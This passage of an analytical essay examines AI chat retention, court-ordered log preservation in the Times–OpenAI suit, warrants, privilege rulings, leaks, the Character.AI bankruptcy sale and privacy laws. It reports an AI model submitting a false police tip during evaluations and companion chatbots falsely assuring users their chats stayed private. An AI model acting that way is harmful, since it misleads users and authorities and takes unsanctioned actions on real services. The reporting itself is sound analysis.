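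A fairer test would start from known attacks. For each attacker whom the police found to have used a chatbot, the provider could state whether and when it had flagged the account, and what it did next. If providers had flagged 12 of 40 such accounts before the attacks, the detection rate would be roughly 30%. The sample would still leave out plots that failed or that a referral prevented, but providers wouldn't be choosing the cases. A similar count for hacking could start from break-ins that victims discovered themselves.

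### Records that nobody searched

A provider can also fail to review evidence it already has. In a letter of 26 February, O'Leary says that OpenAI worked with experts to refine its referral criteria "several months ago", which would be before the shooting on 10 February. If the refined criteria were already in use, OpenAI applied them to new cases but did not reopen the June ban. O'Leary doesn't say whether anyone reviewed earlier bans under them. In February, OpenAI evidently still knew enough about the account to conclude that it would now make a referral, so a search through old violence bans might have led it to the same conclusion before the shooting.

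In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. This was one of several unintended actions on real websites that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October. The company should have been well placed to notice them, because they occurred during its own evaluations and internal use, where customer privacy did not prevent it from reading the logs. The police marked the tip as spam, and no investigation of an innocent person seems to have followed. According to reports in Fortune and The Business Times, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

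A longer retention period would not have shortened that delay; only an earlier search, by a person or a program, could have. If the tip had come from a customer whose traffic is deleted after 30 days, and no filter had flagged it, Anthropic would have deleted the record about a month before anyone looked.

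## What else can happen to stored chats, and what users expect

Other parties may want stored chats even if the provider never searches them. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 over the use of its articles, and other news organisations joined it. They wanted the logs of ChatGPT users, who had no part in the dispute, as evidence of how the chatbot used their journalism.

### The order to stop deleting

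On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles disputes over evidence in the case, ordered OpenAI to preserve "all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". Willison points out in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that the order applied even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it. The news organisations had accused OpenAI of destroying evidence through its automatic deletion. According to The Decoder, OpenAI answered that nobody had proof of this, and that it was speculation to suggest users were deleting chats in bulk to hide legal risks.

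The order covered free and paid personal ChatGPT accounts, Team accounts, and API customers without zero data retention (ZDR). Suppose someone asked about an embarrassing symptom in a temporary chat on 14 May. OpenAI's terms gave them reason to expect the chat to be deleted by mid-June, but it still existed in October.

ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu and API customers with zero data retention (ZDR) were exempt from the preservation order. OpenAI stores Enterprise chats, so those customers were exempt only because the order excluded them, and another court could include them. API customers with ZDR were exempt because OpenAI had no stored chats of theirs to preserve.

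OpenAI's duty to save new chats ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months, and Wang confirmed this in an order of 9 October. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*, notes that the chats already saved remain available for the case and that OpenAI must still keep data from accounts the Times has flagged.

### What ZDR can and can't prevent

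The zero data retention (ZDR) exemption is the clearest evidence that not storing text protects it better than promising to delete it. A court can order a company to keep chats that its policy says it will delete, but the court can't recover a conversation if no copy exists.

This protects past chats better than future ones. In 2007 a federal court in California ordered TorrentSpy, a site for finding downloads, to start keeping visitor data that its servers had held only briefly in memory. A court could in principle give an AI service a similar order, since its servers also hold each request briefly, although Wang did not do so.

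ZDR also has the exceptions described earlier, so a court could demand the flagged conversations that Anthropic may keep for two years or the safety scores that it keeps for seven years. The newer private monitoring systems move the risk to the customer. If a bank keeps 30 days of encrypted chats in its own cloud storage, an opponent in a lawsuit can ask the bank for them, and the bank has the key to decrypt them.

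### Twenty million conversations

In July 2025 the news organisations asked the court for 120 million ChatGPT logs. OpenAI offered 20 million, citing the computer scientist Taylor Berg-Kirkpatrick, who considered that sample statistically valid. The company estimated it would need about 12 weeks to prepare 20 million logs and 36 weeks for 120 million, because it had to remove private details first.

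OpenAI's argument was sound if the question was how often ChatGPT reproduced news articles overall. If it did so in one chat in 10,000, a random sample of 20 million chats would contain about 2,000 such cases, enough to estimate the rate to within about 4%. A sample of 120 million would reduce the margin to about 2%, a small improvement that would require six times as much private text.

But the Times also wanted to see how the rate had changed over 23 months. The smaller sample would contain only about 87 relevant chats per month, giving each monthly figure a margin of error of about 21%, compared with 9% for the larger sample. A margin that wide could easily hide a gradual change. The plaintiffs nevertheless accepted 20 million chats for the time being.

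In October OpenAI offered instead to search the sample and hand over only the chats that involved the plaintiffs' work. Wang refused on 7 November and ordered it to produce all 20 million chats. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026, as Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) describes. Chats unrelated to the news could still matter because OpenAI claims "fair use", a defence in US copyright law that depends partly on what people use ChatGPT for.

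The courts relied on three protections for users. OpenAI had reduced the material from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, it would remove identifying details, and a protective order limited who could see the data and how they could use it. Stein also found that users had a weaker privacy interest than the subjects of secret wiretaps, because users had given OpenAI their words voluntarily. That's true, but someone who accepts that OpenAI holds a chat hasn't necessarily accepted that a newspaper's experts may study it. OpenAI had compared the demand to making Google hand over millions of irrelevant Gmail messages, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025).

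The sample came from chats between December 2022 and November 2024 and excluded business and API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). It therefore predates the preservation order and is separate from the chats that OpenAI had to save in the summer of 2025.

In July 2026 the news organisations asked for sanctions against OpenAI, accusing it of hiding datasets and ChatGPT logs (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* adds that they accuse the company of deleting conversations and concealing for two years that it had tools to search them. In early November 2026 the parties were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling, which can decide claims without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included,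 against New York Times*).

### People who describe their own lives

OpenAI's software removes names and other identifying details from the logs, which often run to more than 5,000 words and may contain addresses or passwords. A program can find most names, addresses and passwords. Anonymizing a chat is harder when the user never gives a name but describes her job, family and illness, because the question is often about those details.

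Suppose a woman in a town of 20,000 writes that she is a nurse, has twins and suffers from an uncommon disease. If one person in 200 is a nurse, one in 80 has twins and one in 500 has the disease, and the three are unrelated, the expected number of residents who fit by chance is

20,000 / (200 × 80 × 500) = 0.0025.

Anyone who matches all of these details is almost certainly the woman described in the chat. If the software removes the town's name, about 41 people in a country of 330 million would match the remaining details. One more detail that applies to one person in 50, such as a former career, would probably leave only her. These figures are invented, but most long conversations about personal problems contain more than four such details.

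In 2006, AOL published about 20 million web searches by some 650,000 people, replacing each name with a number. Reporters at the New York Times soon identified a widow in Georgia from her searches. They could do this because AOL had kept each person's searches together.

A random sample of single conversations includes only fragments of those histories. If OpenAI had 20 billion chats, the sample took one in a thousand. Someone with 500 chats would then have had a 39% chance of having at least one in the sample, but rarely more than one or two. Lawyers on a copyright case also have little reason to look for the nurse, and Ryan Kriger, a former attorney in the Federal Trade Commission's privacy division, told Bloomberg Law that he couldn't imagine them trying. They would break the protective order if they published what they found. The safety of this handover therefore depends at least as much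 on who receives the logs as on what OpenAI removed from them.

Removing more from the chats would protect users better but leave less to study. The plaintiffs have already complained that OpenAI made the data it gave them unfit for analysis, according to Darth Sahara (2026), in *OpenAI оказалась под угрозой жёстких санкций из-за сокрытия улик*.

### Warrants and privilege

The police want identifiable data, because they are looking for a particular person. A provider can choose whether to make the referrals described in the previous section, but it must obey a valid warrant. In the US, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally requires a warrant for the content of stored messages. Lawyers can argue about whether a conversation with a program counts as a message under the Act, but OpenAI's policy is to ask for a warrant before it releases content. The Act also lets an agency make a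 provider preserve existing records for 90 days while the agency applies for a warrant, so the police can still seek chats with a 30-day retention period if they act within the 30 days.

In October 2025 Forbes reported the first known federal warrant requiring OpenAI to identify a user from his prompts. A man suspected of running child abuse websites had told an undercover agent that he used ChatGPT, and shared some harmless prompts, one of them about Sherlock Holmes. When chats are stored, a few distinctive sentences can be used to find a user's name, payment details and every other conversation on the account. In this case investigators had already identified the man, largely from what he told the agent about his life.

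Chats used to prepare a legal defence can also become evidence against the user. In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in February 2026 that a fraud defendant could not withhold about 30 documents he had made with Claude and later sent to his lawyers. Attorney–client privilege protects confidential communications with a lawyer. Claude isn't a lawyer, and Rakoff found no reasonable expectation of confidentiality because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to disclose chats to the authorities. The defendant had also used Claude without instructions from his lawyers, which counted against a separate protection for material prepared for a lawsuit.

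The same month, a Michigan court applied that second protection more generously in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, refusing to make a woman who was representing herself hand over her work with ChatGPT. The court treated the chatbot as a tool, so using it did not amount to showing her work to an opponent. The two rulings conflict less than they appear to, because the person in the other case had lawyers who hadn't asked for the material, while the woman in Michigan was acting as her own lawyer. Neither judge recognised a general privilege for conversations with an AI.

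Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has argued for a legal privilege for conversations with AI because he thinks they should be like talking to a doctor or a lawyer. The privilege would limit what courts could demand, but it wouldn't stop a provider's own staff from reading chats. It also wouldn't have changed how chats were ordinarily stored in the Heppner case, where agents found the documents on devices they seized from the defendant and didn't need Anthropic's copy.

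Stored chats can also be stolen, and some have already leaked without a sophisticated attack. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found a database of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek open to anyone on the internet. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats. In March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. The longer a company stores chats, the more a mistake like DeepSeek's can expose. OpenAI raised this danger when it objected to keeping deleted chats.

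### A bankrupt company's chat histories

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, some of which present themselves as therapists or doctors. Its parent company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed one day earlier, to open the auction with a $10 million offer for the platform, including its users' chats.

Character.AI had more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors, according to Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*. Attorneys general from 41 states and Washington, D.C. objected to the bankrupt company's plan to sell user data. They complained that its privacy policy would not bind the buyer, which could also ignore users' requests to erase their chats. The data originally offered for sale also included internet addresses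 and the risk scores that Character.AI had given flagged users to identify people in trouble.

Section 363 of the US Bankruptcy Code restricts the sale of personal data if the company's privacy policy forbids it. The court must either find that the sale fits the policy or hear from a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent adviser, before it decides. The relevant policy is the one in force when the company files for bankruptcy. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*, reported from a Department of Justice filing that Character.AI had changed its policy on 1 July, while it was already looking for a buyer. The department called the policy "ambiguous" and wanted the company to disclose what earlier versions had promised. This seems fair, since most of the chats presumably date from before July.

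According to *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026), the court ordered the appointment of an ombudsman, and the US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, chose the data privacy expert Lucy Thompson.

The terms had improved by 2 December, when Character.AI announced that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million and that no under-18 accounts or their data would transfer. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denies that this is a sale to a data buyer. It says the new owner will run the service and that users' histories will move with it so they can continue their conversations.

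That is a reasonable purpose, and many users would be upset to lose years of chats, but a company could let them choose. Brinsa reports in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* that the first bid depended on a court order allowing the chats to move without asking users again. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Smalley that customers should at least have to opt in. The exclusion of minors relies on the age in the account, so a 15-year-old who claimed to be 20 counts as an adult. The announcement doesn't address people who have turned 18 since writing their chats.

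The court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December. Until the sale closes, users can still ask for a copy of their data and delete their accounts, according to *Private chats could be part of this AI company's bankruptcy sale* (Bradbury, 2026). The nurse in the earlier example has more to fear from this transfer than from the New York Times case, because the buyer would receive her whole history, attached to her account.

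### Laws that ask for less storage and laws that ask for reports

A provider can break the law by keeping chats too long, but under several newer laws it is expected to know about dangerous incidents and report them.

| Provision | What it asks of a provider | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 5 | Collect data for specified purposes, collect no more than those purposes need, and keep it in identifiable form no longer than they need | Applies since 2018 |
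| GDPR, Article 17 | Erase personal data on request, with exceptions | Applies since 2018 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | For the most capable general-purpose models, track, document and report serious incidents | Applies since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
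| New York's RAISE Act | Report safety incidents within 72 hours | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| California's SB 243 | For companion chatbots, have a protocol for suicidal users and report yearly how often it referred users to crisis services | In force since January 2026; reports start in July 2027 |

The GDPR doesn't set a fixed retention period. A provider can defend keeping logs for 30 days by explaining what misuse it finds in that time, but it would need a better explanation for keeping safety scores for seven years. If it wants to use safety logs for advertising, it can't rely on the safety purpose for which it collected them.

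Article 17 of the GDPR lets a company refuse to erase data that it needs for legal claims, so OpenAI had a possible defense in Europe for complying with Wang's order. But the exception for legal obligations covers only those under EU or European national law, and Article 48 limits the recognition of foreign court orders. OpenAI therefore had a real argument when it told Wang that privacy laws required deletion, though she gave it little weight.

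None of the reporting laws in the table requires a provider to keep every chat. SB 243 forbids identifying details in the yearly reports, and a provider could produce those reports from a running count. An incident report requires more information because somebody has to reconstruct what happened, but a provider could keep the relevant conversations once it noticed an incident and let the rest expire. Federal law on child sexual abuse material works similarly, since the duty to preserve material begins with a report.

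The main pressure to store more chats comes from the need to find incidents a provider hasn't noticed yet. A law that penalises late reporting gives the provider a reason to search widely, and monitoring across requests requires some kind of record. Regulators could reduce this pressure by specifying which records they expect providers to keep and for how long. For example, the EU AI Act requires automatic logs from "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be kept for at least six months, although the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone those rules. Ordinary chatbots don't normally count as high-risk.

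### What users are told, what they believe and what they type

Stanford's *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used California's privacy law as a checklist to study the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six companies appeared to use customers' chats for training by default, and some kept them indefinitely. The researchers had to read 28 documents to find this out, nearly five per company. They studied what the companies had written, not what their systems did, but customers have only the same documents to rely on.

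Some people learn about privacy from the chatbot itself, which is an unreliable source. According to the Justice Department's filing, Character.AI's chatbots told users who asked whether their conversations were private that nothing would leave the chat without their permission. A "therapist" on the platform told consumer groups testing it, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes this promise from the states' court notice. A language model produces such promises because they suit the character, and they have no connection to the company's terms.

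Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 Americans who had used general chatbots for their mental health. Some wrongly believed that the rules that bind a therapist also protected their chats. They took a sympathetic reply as a sign that someone was accountable for keeping their chats confidential. The sample is too small to show how common this mistake is.

In larger surveys, many people said they had shared private information with AI tools. Cisco's *2025 Data Privacy Benchmark Study* surveyed about 2,600 privacy and security professionals in 12 countries. Sixty-four percent worried about accidentally sharing sensitive information through generative AI, yet nearly half admitted entering employees' personal details or other non-public data. The public is unlikely to be more careful than people who protect data for a living. Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025)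 surveyed 1,060 American teenagers, and about a quarter of those who used AI companions said they had shared personal or private information with them.

Both surveys rely on people to report their own behaviour. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action in September 2026, alleging that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of chats and that OpenAI had therefore misled them. Their complaint is evidence that some users feel deceived, but not that they would have typed anything different.

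The best evidence of what people type comes from chats themselves. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) studied conversations from WildChat, a public collection whose users got free access to ChatGPT after accepting a notice that researchers could collect their chats. Personally identifying information appeared in 48% of the translation requests and 16% of the requests to edit code. Users also discussed sexual preferences and drug habits, which software that looks for names and addresses would miss. Agreeing to the notice clearly didn't make these users cautious, but the result can't show how the average user responds to such a notice, because people who object to being recorded would probably have gone elsewhere.

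News of surveillance may have a stronger effect than a consent notice. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, found that visits to Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism fell by nearly 30% after June 2013, when the public learned how much internet traffic the US government was collecting. Reading an encyclopedia is different from confiding in a chatbot, and an arrest in Florida is smaller news than a worldwide surveillance programme, but the same method could help estimate the harm that police referrals do by scaring people into silence. A provider could publish weekly counts of conversations about violent thoughts or suicide, so that outsiders could check whether they drop after a widely reported arrest.
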